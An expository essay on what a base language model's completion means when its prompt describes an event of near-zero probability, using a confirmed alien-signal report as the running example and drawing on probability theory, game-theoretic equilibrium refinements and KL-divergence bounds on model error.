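# Conditioning a predictor on events of near-zero probability

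## Prompts, conditional probability and what counts as near-zero

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to what comes next, given what it has received so far. The best-known predictors are language models. The simplest of these are base models, which are trained only to predict text and have not been further trained to act as an assistant. A user gives a base model some text, called the prompt, and the model continues it with more text, called the completion. Conditioning a predictor on evidence means giving it that evidence as input and reading off the probabilities it then assigns.

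The evidence in a prompt can be an event that has not happened, such as a war between two countries at peace or a cure for a disease that has none. A base model will continue such a prompt as fluently as it continues a recipe. But when the event is unprecedented, meaning that it does not occur in the predictor's training data, it is much less clear what the resulting probabilities are based on.

Suppose a newspaper report begins, "Astronomers confirmed yesterday that a radio signal came from an extraterrestrial civilisation." What should a base model write next? No such signal has been confirmed, and scientists have yet to find concrete signs of any life beyond Earth, let alone of technology, as Starr (2026) notes in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*.

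The model could continue the sentence in several sensible ways that have almost nothing in common. It could write the rest of a real report. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) gives the current draft of researchers' rules for responding to a detection. The draft asks a discoverer to seek independent observations from several facilities and more than one organisation, and it rules out any reply to the signal before international consultation. A real report might therefore name the second telescope and quote someone on why no reply has been sent. The model could instead describe something less than first contact. *Scientists Confirm First Direct Radio Signal Detected From Alien World* (Leong, 2026) reported natural radio emission from a planet orbiting another star, though a hasty reader could take the headline for news of aliens. The model could also treat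 the sentence as the opening of a novel.

### From next-token prediction to conditional probability

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, counted about 4.7 characters per token in BBC news articles. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these along a text of T tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

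P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". A model's learned distribution is the set of probabilities it implies in this way for whole texts. This distribution exists only as a rule for computing the next factor, not as a stored list.

Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in the training texts. It does this by reducing the training loss, the average of −log₂ P(actual next token | preceding tokens), which measures surprise in bits. A token with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, a token with probability 1/8 carries three, and a one-in-a-million token carries about 20. The sum over a text is also the length in bits to which the model could losslessly compress it. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) uses this fact to test base models.

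*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues that lowering a model's next-token loss also makes its longer completions hard for a checker of limited size to distinguish from real text. But this guarantee is an average over openings drawn from the training distribution, so an opening that never occurs there has no weight in it.

Conditional probability itself has a short formula. For events A and B,

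P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0.

In *Conditional Probabilities*, the philosopher Easwaran calls this the basic mathematical fact about conditional probability "where this is defined". Whether it also serves as a definition is disputed, and Hájek argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that it does not. For text, B is the event that a document opens with the prompt, and A is the event that a particular completion follows. If the prompt has probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, and the prompt together with a certain completion has probability 2⁻⁶³⁰, then the completion has conditional probability 2⁻³⁰, which is an ordinary number even though it is the ratio of two minute ones.

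The ratio is hard to estimate when few training examples match the prompt. Suppose 40 training stories open by announcing a possible alien signal and 30 of them go on to blame interference. The ratio of counts is 3/4, and training loss rises if the model's prediction strays far from it. With only one such story, the ratio is 0 or 1, depending on what a single journalist wrote. With none, it is 0/0, which is undefined. A base model still produces a completion because it computes the probability of each next token directly, without dividing.

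When the data don't determine a prediction, it depends on the learner's inductive bias and on smoothing. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data equally well. For example, a learner that continues 2, 4, 8 with 16 prefers doubling to adding 2, then 4, then 6, which fits the same numbers but gives 14. Smoothing is any procedure, explicit or implicit, that gives probability to outcomes absent from the data. A simple version adds one to every count before dividing by the new total, so an outcome that never occurred gets a small probability instead of zero.

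### Why a tiny probability is normal

The figure of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ is about right for a short piece of news. Tan and colleagues measured how well 80 base models compress newly published text. Models with more than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) compressed news to about 7.5 to 8.3 per cent of its original size. An uncompressed character of English takes eight bits, so that is 0.6 to 0.67 bits per character, or roughly 3 bits per token. A 200-token passage therefore takes about 600 bits to encode, which means its exact wording has a probability of about one in 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, even if it reports something as ordinary as a council budget.

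*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that when a model generates a long text, the surprise per token is almost always close to the average implied by the model's own token probabilities. Information theorists call the set of such texts the typical set. It often excludes the single most probable text, as *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable run of 200 tosses is 200 heads, but even that run is so improbable that nobody should expect to see it.

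It isn't a bad sign either if a prompt's exact wording is new. OLMo 2 1B, one of the small open models that Scheibner and colleagues used, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or about 2⁴². If ordinary prose carries 3 bits per token, a typical fourteen-token passage has a probability of 2⁻⁴², so a longer one would appear, on average, less than once in a corpus of that size. Nearly every prompt longer than a sentence is therefore absent from the training data, but base models can still handle these prompts because the patterns in them are familiar.

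The important quantity is the rarity of the kind of situation described. Suppose that under the learned distribution one news story in a million reports a confirmed alien signal, and that the wording of such a story takes the usual 600 bits to encode once the subject is settled. The whole story then takes about 620 bits. The 20 bits in excess of ordinary text are easy to miss, because two strong models can differ by more than that on the same stories. In Tan and colleagues' results, Gemma-4-31B compressed news to 7.46 per cent and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base to 8.25 per cent, a gap of about 60 bits over 200 tokens.

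Genre shifts the total further. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.56 nats per token on amateur fiction, or about 3.7 bits, with children's stories lower and modern poetry higher. (A nat is the unit of surprise under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) At that rate, 200 tokens of an ordinary short story have a total surprise of 740 bits, and ranking by total surprise alone would make the story stranger than first contact.

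A fairer comparison gives the model the same opening twice and changes only the event, so that the signal comes from a civilisation in one version and from a pulsar, a dead star that emits radio pulses, in the other. If the surprise is 20 bits higher for the civilisation version, the learned distribution makes that version about a million times less probable. This still measures the probability of texts rather than events, because novels and hoaxes also contain the civilisation sentence and lower its surprise without adding a genuine report.

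### Zero, near-zero and merely uncommon

A zero-probability prompt is one that the process generating the training data could never produce. The clearest examples come from artificial languages. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) considers a source that emits only strings of a's followed by equally many b's. Such a string can begin with "aab" but not with "abaa". Because the probability of "abaa" is exactly zero, the ratio formula divides by zero and the true distribution over completions is undefined, but a model trained on that source still outputs a distribution.

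Ordinary language has few such cases, since it is hard to name a readable sentence that nobody could ever post on the internet. The realistic worry is the near-zero prompt, which describes a kind of situation so rare in the training distribution that few or no training texts show it. Reizinger and colleagues treat prompts with "vanishingly small" probability as a separate case. Unlike "abaa", a near-zero prompt has a correct conditional distribution, but the training texts contain almost no evidence of what it is. A genuine newspaper report of a confirmed signal is an example of such a prompt.

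News of unconfirmed signals is uncommon, but there is too much of it to count as near-zero. *These two signals are the closest we've come to alien contact* (Gunn, 2026) describes two of the best-known cases: the 72-second "Wow!" signal of 1977, which nobody has picked up again, and a 2019 signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, which looked promising until researchers found it in data from times when the telescope was pointing elsewhere. *A Wavelet-Integrated Search Pipeline for Narrowband Technosignatures in FAST Observations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a search with FAST, China's 500-metre radio telescope, that began with 139,127 detections from 33 planetary systems and ended with two worth a closer look. One was interference. The other, from the direction of the star K2-155, appeared in only one of two polarisation channels, and similar features appeared when the telescope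 pointed at three other stars that day. The researchers decline to call it "a robust detection". *Is this an alien radio signal from a super-Earth exoplanet?* (Anderson, 2026), written for a general audience, also concludes that the signal was probably interference.

These stories follow the same pattern, with excitement giving way to checks that usually point to interference. A base model trained on enough of them has good evidence about how the next one will go. Changing "possible" to "confirmed" barely alters the wording, but most of that evidence no longer applies.

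How rare an event is depends on how finely it is described, so no numerical cut-off can define near-zero. A budget vote in a particular village on a particular wet Tuesday is unprecedented, while "news about astronomy" is common. The description has to include whatever the completion depends on. The rest of the budget story depends on very little that other budget stories don't show, but what governments, churches and stock markets do after a confirmed extraterrestrial signal depends on the confirmation, which has no precedent in the data.

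### Two ways for a completion to go wrong

Training data sometimes doesn't determine a conditional probability. Two models can predict the training texts equally well and still continue the first sentence of the signal report differently. One might continue with a calm press conference and the other with panic buying, and nothing in the training data would count against either. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) warn that if we know only that a model was trained on prediction, it "could have arbitrary behavior off-distribution", that is, on inputs unlike its training data.

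In other cases the model has the conditional right, but that conditional describes a different world from the one the user meant. The user wants to know how governments would respond to real contact. On Hubinger and colleagues' account, however, a prompt conditions only on its words existing somewhere in the world, not on the reported event having happened. If most documents that open with the sentence are novels, the correct completion is a chapter of a novel. As they note, adding a label does not solve this, because typing "New York Times" above a story differs from observing the story at the newspaper's own web address.

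The two failures can produce the same text. A completion in which the president addresses the nation and the aliens answer within the hour might be a guess that no data constrained, or it might be an accurate prediction of a thriller. Training texts about the event, or about something close enough to it, would improve the guess. If the model is predicting a thriller, more data of the same sort would only confirm that a thriller was the right prediction, so the user has to change the prompt until fiction no longer explains it. But that change can make an unconstrained guess more likely, because a prompt that rules out novels and hoaxes leaves only a genuine report of a confirmed signal, and the training data contain no examples of that.

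## What conditional probability means when the evidence has probability zero

When no training text matches a prompt, the ratio of counts is 0/0. The same problem can occur with true probabilities. P(A and B) can't exceed P(B), so if P(B) = 0, then P(A and B) = 0 and the ratio formula gives 0/0. Multiplying both sides by P(B) doesn't help, because the formula becomes P(A | B) × 0 = 0, which is true for any value of P(A | B). Knowing every unconditional probability exactly, as if from unlimited data, would therefore not determine P(A | B).

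Evidence with probability zero can turn up when a quantity varies continuously, so we need to define what conditioning on it means. A random point on a globe, for example, has some exact longitude, and each exact longitude has probability zero. We don't need a definition for "abaa" from the source that emits only a's followed by equally many b's, since that source will never emit it. Assigning probabilities differently can't give every longitude a positive probability. At most ten mutually exclusive events can have probability 1/10 or more, at most a thousand can have 1/1000 or more, and so on. All the mutually exclusive events with positive probability therefore fit on a list, perhaps an endless one, but there are too many longitudes to fit on any list.

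### Leaving it undefined

Textbooks usually define P(A | B) as P(A and B)/P(B), which leaves it undefined when P(B) = 0. Hájek objects that some of the undefined values seem obvious. If a random point on the Earth lies on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. The probability of any possible event given itself is surely 1, even when the event has probability zero.

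One way to save the formula is to require that a rational person give probability zero only to contradictions, which philosophers call regularity. Hájek replies that ordinary learning violates this requirement. Someone who conditions on learning that a die landed odd now gives probability zero to its having landed even, though that isn't a contradiction. Giving every longitude a positive probability also requires infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. Hájek objects that nobody can specify one. The usual proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice, which says that certain objects exist without showing how to construct them, so writing "the probability is ε" doesn't pick out a particular number.

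His case against the ratio formula also uses examples where the condition has no assigned probability. If Joe tosses a fair coin, it lands heads with probability 1/2, even though nobody has said who Joe is or how likely he is to toss it. Easwaran finds the probability-zero cases more convincing, because Joe's toss may be part of the background against which one assigns probabilities, in which case no probability is missing.

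### One circle, two answers

Andrey Kolmogorov, who gave probability its standard axioms in 1933, defined conditional probabilities when the evidence has probability zero, but only for whole families of events. A family is a set of mutually exclusive events, one of which must occur, such as all the possible readings of an instrument. The conditional probabilities across the family must average to the unconditional probability.

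The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox shows why the family matters. Suppose we pick a random point on a perfectly spherical Earth, with equal areas equally likely, and the point lies on the great circle through Greenwich and both poles. How likely is it to be within 30 degrees of the equator?

Those stretches make up a third of the circle, so 1/3 looks right. But take the family of all great circles through the poles. The zone within 30 degrees of the equator covers half of the Earth's surface. The circles are all alike, so each must have the same conditional probability, and the average has to be 1/2. The answer is therefore 1/2. To get the whole density, start from the joint density of latitude φ and longitude, which is (cos φ)/4π, and divide by the density of longitude alone, which is 1/2π:

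density of latitude, given longitude = (cos φ)/2

The probability of lying between latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ is then (sin φ₂ − sin φ₁)/2. The stretches within 30 degrees of a pole make up a third of the circle but have a probability of only about 0.13.

The same circle also belongs to a different family, the circles parallel to it, which amounts to tipping the coordinates so that the Greenwich circle becomes the new equator. Rotating the globe about the new axis slides the circle along itself and changes nothing else, so the density along it must be uniform, and the answer is 1/3.

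A strip between two nearby meridians is widest at the equator, half as wide at latitude 60, and narrows to nothing at the poles. However thin the strip gets, most of its area stays at low latitudes. A strip between two circles parallel to the Greenwich circle has almost the same width all the way round. Both strips shrink to the same circle. A navigator who has measured her longitude very precisely should use the cosine density, while one who knows only that she is within a metre of the circle should use the uniform density.

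The same effect can arise without a sphere when one event can be measured in two ways. Easwaran cites a textbook exercise in which X and Y are independent, each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two are found to be equal. If we learn this from their difference, X − Y = 0, the density of their common value x is proportional to exp(−x²), which is highest at zero. If we learn it from their ratio, X/Y = 1, the density is proportional to |x| exp(−x²), which vanishes at zero.

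Some statisticians find this unacceptable, arguing that a person who has learned that X equals Y has learned one fact and needs one answer. Easwaran replies that people learn facts by some procedure, and the procedure determines the family. The same issue arises in an old puzzle where every event has positive probability. Two of three prisoners will be executed. The third prisoner asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names the first. If the third prisoner conditions on "the first prisoner will die", his chance of survival seems to rise from 1/3 to 1/2. But the guard might have named the second prisoner instead, so the right family consists of the guard's possible answers. If the guard is equally likely to name either prisoner when both will die, the chance stays at 1/3.

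Another, less familiar gap in Kolmogorov's method is that it fixes the conditional probabilities for almost all of the family but for no particular member. Changing them for one meridian leaves all the averages the same, because that meridian has probability zero. On the sphere, one can fill the gap by requiring a continuous density, but Easwaran sees no good reason to think that one will always exist.

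### Starting from conditional probability

The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi reversed the usual order. They took P(A | B) as the basic notion and laid down axioms for it, of which the most important is

P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C).

The ratio formula follows when P(B | C) is positive. If P(B | C) is zero, P(A | B and C) can still have a value, but the axiom doesn't determine it. Hájek also recommends this order.

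In one of Easwaran's examples, P(A) = 1/2 and P(B) = 0. Popper's axioms then allow P(A | B) to be any number from 0 to 1, so the modeler has to choose the value. For languages with finitely many basic sentences, John Kemeny proved in 1955 that a system of Popper's kind amounts to a ranked list of ordinary probability distributions. To condition on B, one takes the first distribution on the list that gives B a positive probability and applies the ratio formula to it. The top distribution supplies all the unconditional probabilities and does not constrain those below it.

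Philosophers often mention Rényi alongside Popper, but Rényi's mature theory doesn't cover conditioning on events of probability zero, because one of its axioms excludes them as conditions. He mainly wanted to handle cases where the total measure is infinite, such as a uniform distribution over an infinite plane, where probabilities make sense only within some finite region.

Theories that give every event its own conditional probabilities, whatever family it comes from, can't keep Kolmogorov's averaging in general. Suppose two people each draw a whole number, with no number likelier than any other. Whatever the first person draws, only finitely many numbers are smaller, so the second number is larger with probability 1. The same reasoning applies with the two people swapped. An onlooker would therefore know in advance that seeing the first number will make her certain that the second is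 larger, and that seeing the second will make her certain that the first is larger. Countable additivity, the standard rule for adding up infinitely many probabilities, excludes a lottery like this, but only by requiring some numbers to be likelier than others.

### Two causes of the same evidence

The difficulty arises even with finitely many possibilities. Suppose a report of a confirmed alien signal would appear on the front page if there were a real detection or a hoax, and not otherwise. The posterior probability of a detection, given the report, is then the prior probability of a detection divided by the sum of the prior probabilities of a detection and a hoax.

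| Weight of a detection | Weight of a hoax | Posterior for a detection | When e = 0.001 | As e goes to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | e² | 1/(1 + e) | 0.999 | 1 |
| e² | e | e/(1 + e) | 0.001 | 0 |
| e | e | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1/2 |

In every row, the probability of the report goes to zero, and the limit is the same distribution, in which there is no report. The posterior therefore can't be recovered from the limit. Other weights give other posteriors. For example, if a detection has weight e and a hoax has weight 3e, the posterior probability of a detection is 1/4 for every positive e.

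### Beliefs after a move that should never happen

Game theorists have worked on this problem for decades, because events of probability zero can affect how everyone plays. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only her own plan. If the plans never call for a certain move, that move has probability zero. But players may avoid the move only because of how an opponent would respond, and that response depends on what the opponent would believe after seeing the move. As Milchtaich notes, Bayes' rule can't supply these beliefs, because it would have to condition on an event that has probability zero under the plans. The standard remedy is to specify the beliefs as part of the solution, along with the plans.

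Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, required each player's plan to be the best available from every point in the game onwards, given her beliefs there, including points that the plans never reach. The beliefs must also be consistent. If players occasionally make mistakes, so that every move has positive probability, Bayes' rule determines the beliefs at every point. Beliefs are consistent if they are the limit of beliefs computed this way, for some sequence of mistake probabilities that shrink to zero.

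In a small game, Ann can stop, go left or go right. If she doesn't stop, Bob learns only that she didn't, and he wins a prize if he correctly guesses which way she went. Ann gets 2 for stopping and 1 for going right. For going left, she gets 3 if Bob guesses left and 0 if he guesses right. Suppose Ann plans to stop, and Bob plans to guess right if she doesn't. Ann has no reason to change, since going left would get her 0 and going right 1.

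Whether Bob's guess makes sense depends on Ann's mistakes. If she goes right by mistake with probability e and left with probability e², Bob becomes certain that she went right as e approaches zero, and the equilibrium holds. If the probabilities are swapped, he should guess left. Ann would then do better to go left and collect 3, so she would no longer stop. Kreps and Wilson's definition requires only that some pattern of mistakes support the equilibrium, so it admits both the equilibrium in which Ann stops and one in which she goes left.

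*Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) shows that a player with consistent beliefs cannot always explain an unexpected move by some alternative set of plans that the players might have been following. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that such an explanation always exists.

A ranked list of theories can replace the vanishing mistakes. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) gave each decision-maker a primary theory about the world, a secondary one, and so on. In *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Halpern (2018) describes an agent who discards the first hypothesis after observing something that hypothesis gave probability zero, and then judges by the next. This is essentially the list that Kemeny found in Popper's system. For the newspaper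 report, the primary theory is that no such report will appear. If a detection has weight e and a hoax has weight e², the detection is the secondary theory and the hoax is the third. If their weights are equal, a single secondary theory gives each probability 1/2.

A companion paper, *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (1991), proves that ranked lists and vanishing mistakes are interchangeable for finite games. It also contains a game in which the players' choices depend on the ranking. The first player chooses Top, Middle or Bottom, and the second chooses Left, Centre or Right. The second player expects Middle, against which Centre and Right both give her 2. Against Top, Centre gives her 1 and Right gives her 0. Against Bottom, Centre gives her 2 and Right gives her 3. She should therefore prefer Right if Bottom is the more likely mistake and Centre if Top is.

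One refinement, proper equilibrium, settles the question by assuming that a mistake is infinitely less likely than any other that loses the player less. If the first player expects Centre, she loses 1 by playing Top instead of Middle, but nothing by playing Bottom. Bottom is then the more likely mistake, so the second player switches to Right, and Middle with Centre is not a proper equilibrium. This is a substantive assumption about how people err, which suits a player who takes more care when more is at stake, but not one whose mistakes are unrelated to the stakes, such as pressing the wrong key.

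### Why a language model always has an answer

A language model never meets 0/0. Its last step starts from a numerical score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)]

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability at every position, and so does every finite text. In Hájek's terms, the learned distribution is regular, and it doesn't need infinitesimals to be so. The ratio formula therefore works for every prompt, even "abaa". Smoothing methods for word counts also ensure this. A computer may round a prompt's probability down to zero, but this doesn't affect the completion, because the model never divides by that probability.

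A language model is closer to Popper's system than to the textbook's because it starts from conditional probabilities. But its predictions for ordinary text don't determine what it predicts after a prompt that the source of its training text could never produce.

Conditioning on a near-zero prompt has the same weakness. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 10⁻⁹ to a report caused by a real detection and 10⁻¹² to one caused by a hoax. Given the report, the probability of a detection is 99.9 per cent. Under a second model with the two numbers swapped, it is 0.1 per cent. Yet before the report appears, the probabilities the two models assign to any event need not differ by more than about one in a billion.

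Game theorists choose which small mistakes to assume and can defend their choice, but nobody chooses a language model's tiny probabilities. At each position in a training text, training pushes down the score of every token that didn't come next, in proportion to that token's current probability. A token already at one in a billion gets almost no push. Its score depends mostly on what the model has learned from other text, because the same parameters produce the scores for every prompt.

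## How little training fixes the predictions after a rare prompt

Training lowers a model's average error over whole texts. A rare prompt contributes so little to this average that a model can do very well overall and still be badly wrong after that prompt. The chain rule for KL divergence shows how wrong it can be.

Let P be the distribution that generates the training texts, and let Q be the model's learned distribution. The KL divergence between them is

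KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all texts x and the natural logarithm gives the answer in nats. This is the extra surprise per text, on average, from predicting with Q instead of P. It is also the only part of the loss that a better model could remove. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide the expected loss into an irreducible part, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and a reducible part, which is the mean KL divergence.

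### Dividing by the probability of the prompt

Split each text into an opening b of some fixed length and a continuation y. Since P(x) = P(b) × P(y | b), and likewise for Q, the logarithm splits into two parts:

KL(P ‖ Q) = [KL between the openings] + Σ P(b) × KL(P(· | b) ‖ Q(· | b)).

The first part is the error in predicting how texts open. The sum is the error in continuing them, with each opening weighted by how often it occurs. KL divergence is never negative, so no single term can exceed the total. If the total is at most ε, then for any prompt b with positive probability,

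KL(P(· | b) ‖ Q(· | b)) ≤ ε / P(b).

For a model within 0.01 nats of the true distribution over whole texts, the limits are as follows.

| Probability of the prompt | Largest possible error after it | What such an error allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 nats | Probabilities of events can be off by up to about 22 percentage points |
| 10⁻³ | 10 nats | A continuation that is certain can get a probability of 1 in 22,000 |
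| 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 nats | A 200-token continuation can be worse than random tokens |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10 million nats | In practice, anything |

A model that chose 200 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have an error of only about 1,900 nats on ordinary news, so a model can stay within a limit of 10,000 nats without writing English.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If Q matches P everywhere except after b, all of the error comes from predictions after b, and the two sides of the bound are equal. Suppose a report of a confirmed alien signal has probability 10⁻⁹, and such reports go on to describe a calm public with probability 0.999 and a panic with probability 0.001. A model that swaps these two probabilities has an error of 6.9 nats after the prompt, but this adds only 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ nats to its total error, less than a millionth of the 0.01 allowed.

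The bound is useless for almost any single long prompt, since the exact wording of even a story about a council budget has a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. But the same reasoning applies to a set of prompts. If the set has total probability P(B), the average error across it is at most ε/P(B), which is a useful limit for council-budget stories because they are common enough as a group. In a broad set, a low average is possible even with large errors on unusual members. If stories about confirmed alien signals make up a millionth of the stories about astronomy, a model can get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its average error for astronomy.

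Real models also have an ε far above 0.01 nats. Tan and colleagues' compression results show a difference of about 60 bits, or 40 nats, between two strong base models over 200 tokens of news. The irreducible part of the loss is the same for both, so the weaker model's ε on that news must be at least 40 nats. Nobody can say exactly what the stronger model's ε is, because the irreducible loss is uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put it at 0.317 nats per byte for recent web text, but they also consider values from 0.260 to 0.334, a range of 74 nats for a text of 1,000 bytes.

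Longer texts tend to make ε larger. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even for a simple family of models with one adjustable number, the KL divergence over whole sequences can grow in proportion to their length. If ε is 40 nats, the bound allows an error of 400 nats after a prompt that opens one text in ten. Models do much better than the bound on common prompts because their errors aren't all concentrated after a single prompt. The bound only shows where the loss would fail to penalise such a concentration.

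### Too few examples

Counting examples leads to the same conclusion. If a situation has probability 10⁻¹² per document, a corpus of 10¹⁰ documents contains 0.01 examples of it on average, and about 99 in 100 such corpora contain none. A corpus would need 10¹² documents to contain one example on average.

Chen and colleagues work through a case with two outcomes, one of them rare. If the rare outcome has probability p and the data contain fewer than about 1/p examples, it has a substantial chance of never appearing. The model that best fits the data then gives it probability zero. If it occurs later, the surprise is infinite, so the KL divergence is infinite too.

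Chen and colleagues propose a less strict measure, the coverage profile. For a chosen number N, it is the probability of drawing a prompt and a response such that the true distribution makes the response at least N times as likely as the model does. This measure suits someone who samples many answers from a model and keeps the best, because good answers then need only a reasonable chance of appearing. In the two-outcome case, the coverage profile stays small even when the KL divergence is infinite, because missing the rare outcome adds at most p. Chen and colleagues also prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage faster than low KL divergence, with much less dependence on the length of the text.

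This is good news for common tasks, but the coverage profile is still an average over prompts. A model can fail completely on prompts with a combined probability of 10⁻⁹ and worsen its coverage profile by at most 10⁻⁹. A guarantee for those prompts alone again requires dividing the bound by their probability.

Even when the data contain some examples, a model may learn little from them. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) groups pieces of knowledge by how often they appear in training and tracks the loss on each group as models get larger. Small models learn only the most frequent knowledge, and larger ones gradually learn rarer knowledge too.

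### Different models with the same loss

Two distributions are non-identifiable when no amount of data can distinguish them. Reizinger and colleagues describe three forms of this problem in language models. In parameter non-identifiability, models with different parameters make identical predictions but can respond differently to further training. The other two forms affect the completions.

Functional non-identifiability means that models can fit a source equally well yet complete zero-probability prompts differently. For example, if the source produces a's followed by equally many b's, one model might continue "abaa" by adding two b's, to make the numbers equal, while another adds only a's. Both can have a KL divergence of exactly zero if they agree on every prompt that the source can produce. Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers to nearly the same loss on this source and got very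 different completions of such prompts. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues found in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) that the choice of architecture also affects these completions.

When every text has positive probability, a KL divergence of exactly zero determines the completion of every prompt. But no real model reaches zero, so Reizinger and colleagues define a weaker notion, ε-non-identifiability. A property of distributions is ε-non-identifiable if some distribution p has it and another distribution q lacks it, even though KL(p ‖ q) is at most ε.

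This definition is easy to satisfy on its own. A coin that lands heads 50.1 per cent of the time has the property "heads is more likely than tails", and a coin that lands heads 49.9 per cent of the time lacks it, yet the divergence between them is only 0.000008 nats. This case isn't troubling, because the coins behave almost identically. Rare prompts are more troubling because behaviour after them can change a lot with an equally small divergence.

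Reizinger and colleagues' main example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Jefferson was American" and several similar pairs, a model with this ability completes "Gandhi was" with "Indian". Their Proposition 3.1 starts from an artificial source of text. The source picks a hidden concept, such as nationality, and then generates the text from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. The concept sets the probability of each move. Xie and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under certain assumptions, a perfect predictor of such a source learns in context once the prompt contains enough examples.

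The proposition constructs a near-perfect predictor that doesn't. It goes as follows:

1. Copy the true distribution p everywhere except on texts with the exact form of a prompt, meaning n example pairs with a delimiter after each, then a test input and an answer.
2. On those texts, change only the probabilities of the two most likely answers. If the correct answer had 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, give them 0.44 and 0.46. The sum is still 0.9, but the wrong answer now comes first.
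3. Work out the cost. If the new gap between the two answers is a small number δ, the logarithm of p/q on any altered text is at most ln(2/(1 − δ)), or about 0.7 nats.
4. Multiply by the probability of such texts. A delimiter has to appear at every required position, and the chance of this is at most cⁿ for some c below 1.

The total divergence is therefore at most ln(2/(1 − δ)) × cⁿ. If c is 1/2 and the prompt has 20 examples, the bound is less than a millionth of a nat. Adding examples makes the task clearer to a good predictor, but it also makes the prompt rarer, so altering the predictions after it adds less to the total divergence.

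The wrong answer wins by only 0.02 in the proof, but the result would also hold for a larger margin. Making the model almost certain of the wrong answer would add a few nats to the loss per altered text instead of 0.7, and the factor cⁿ would shrink this just as quickly. The assumption that prompts of this form are rare is more questionable. Real training data include quizzes, glossaries and other lists of examples, and a model that failed on all of them would have a noticeably higher loss. The proof also treats the concept behind the prompt as one point in a continuum, so texts about this exact concept have probability zero in training. The proposition is more convincing for prompts that are rare, such as the report of a confirmed signal, than for in-context learning as people normally use it.

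It also shows only that the bad predictor exists, not that training would find it. Reizinger and colleagues accept this, noting that even small transformers with imperfect loss do learn in context, and they credit inductive bias. They see it as working like a prior distribution over models, because training reaches some of the equally good models more often than others.

### What common prompts contribute

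The bound and the proposition both compare the true distribution with a model that can be wrong after one prompt and right after all others. But a neural network uses the same parameters to make predictions after every prompt, so training on common prompts also changes its predictions after rare ones. The training data can therefore affect how the network completes a prompt that never appears in them.

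A small model with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose a news story is about either an ordinary astronomical object or a possible alien civilisation, and the finding is either confirmed or unconfirmed. The model predicts whether the story will quote a head of government.

| Kind of story | Odds of a quotation in the training data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary object, unconfirmed | 1 to 100 |
| Alien civilisation, unconfirmed | 2 to 100 |
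| Ordinary object, confirmed | 3 to 100 |
| Alien civilisation, confirmed | No examples |

If the model adds one number to the log-odds for aliens and another for confirmation, then predicting the three kinds of story in the data well also fixes its prediction for the fourth, which has both. Aliens double the odds and confirmation triples them, so the odds for the fourth are 6 to 100, a probability of about 6 per cent. The ε/P(b) bound is therefore much too pessimistic for this model.

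Suppose the model also adds a third number when a story has both features. No training story has both, so this number never affects the loss and training on the loss never changes it. If it starts at zero, the answer is still 6 per cent. If it starts at 6.9, which multiplies the odds by 1,000, the answer is 98 per cent. The two versions fit the data equally well. A training procedure that also shrinks unused numbers towards zero would favour 6 per cent, whether or not that was right.

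The completion therefore depends on both the data, which supplied the two effects, and the inductive bias, which supplied the rule for combining them. If the data had put the odds for confirmed ordinary findings at 5:100, the first model's answer would have risen from 6:100 to 10:100. The answer is good if the combining rule is true of the world, but we can't check the rule directly because no stories have both features.

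Real language models share a great deal between prompts. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large tables of models' scores, with a row for each prompt and columns for possible continuations and next tokens. The tables were approximately low-rank, meaning each row was close to a weighted sum of a limited number of basic rows. If a model had learned every prompt separately, the rows would be largely unrelated. The low-rank structure was missing from an untrained copy of OLMo-1b, a small open model, and appeared early in its training.

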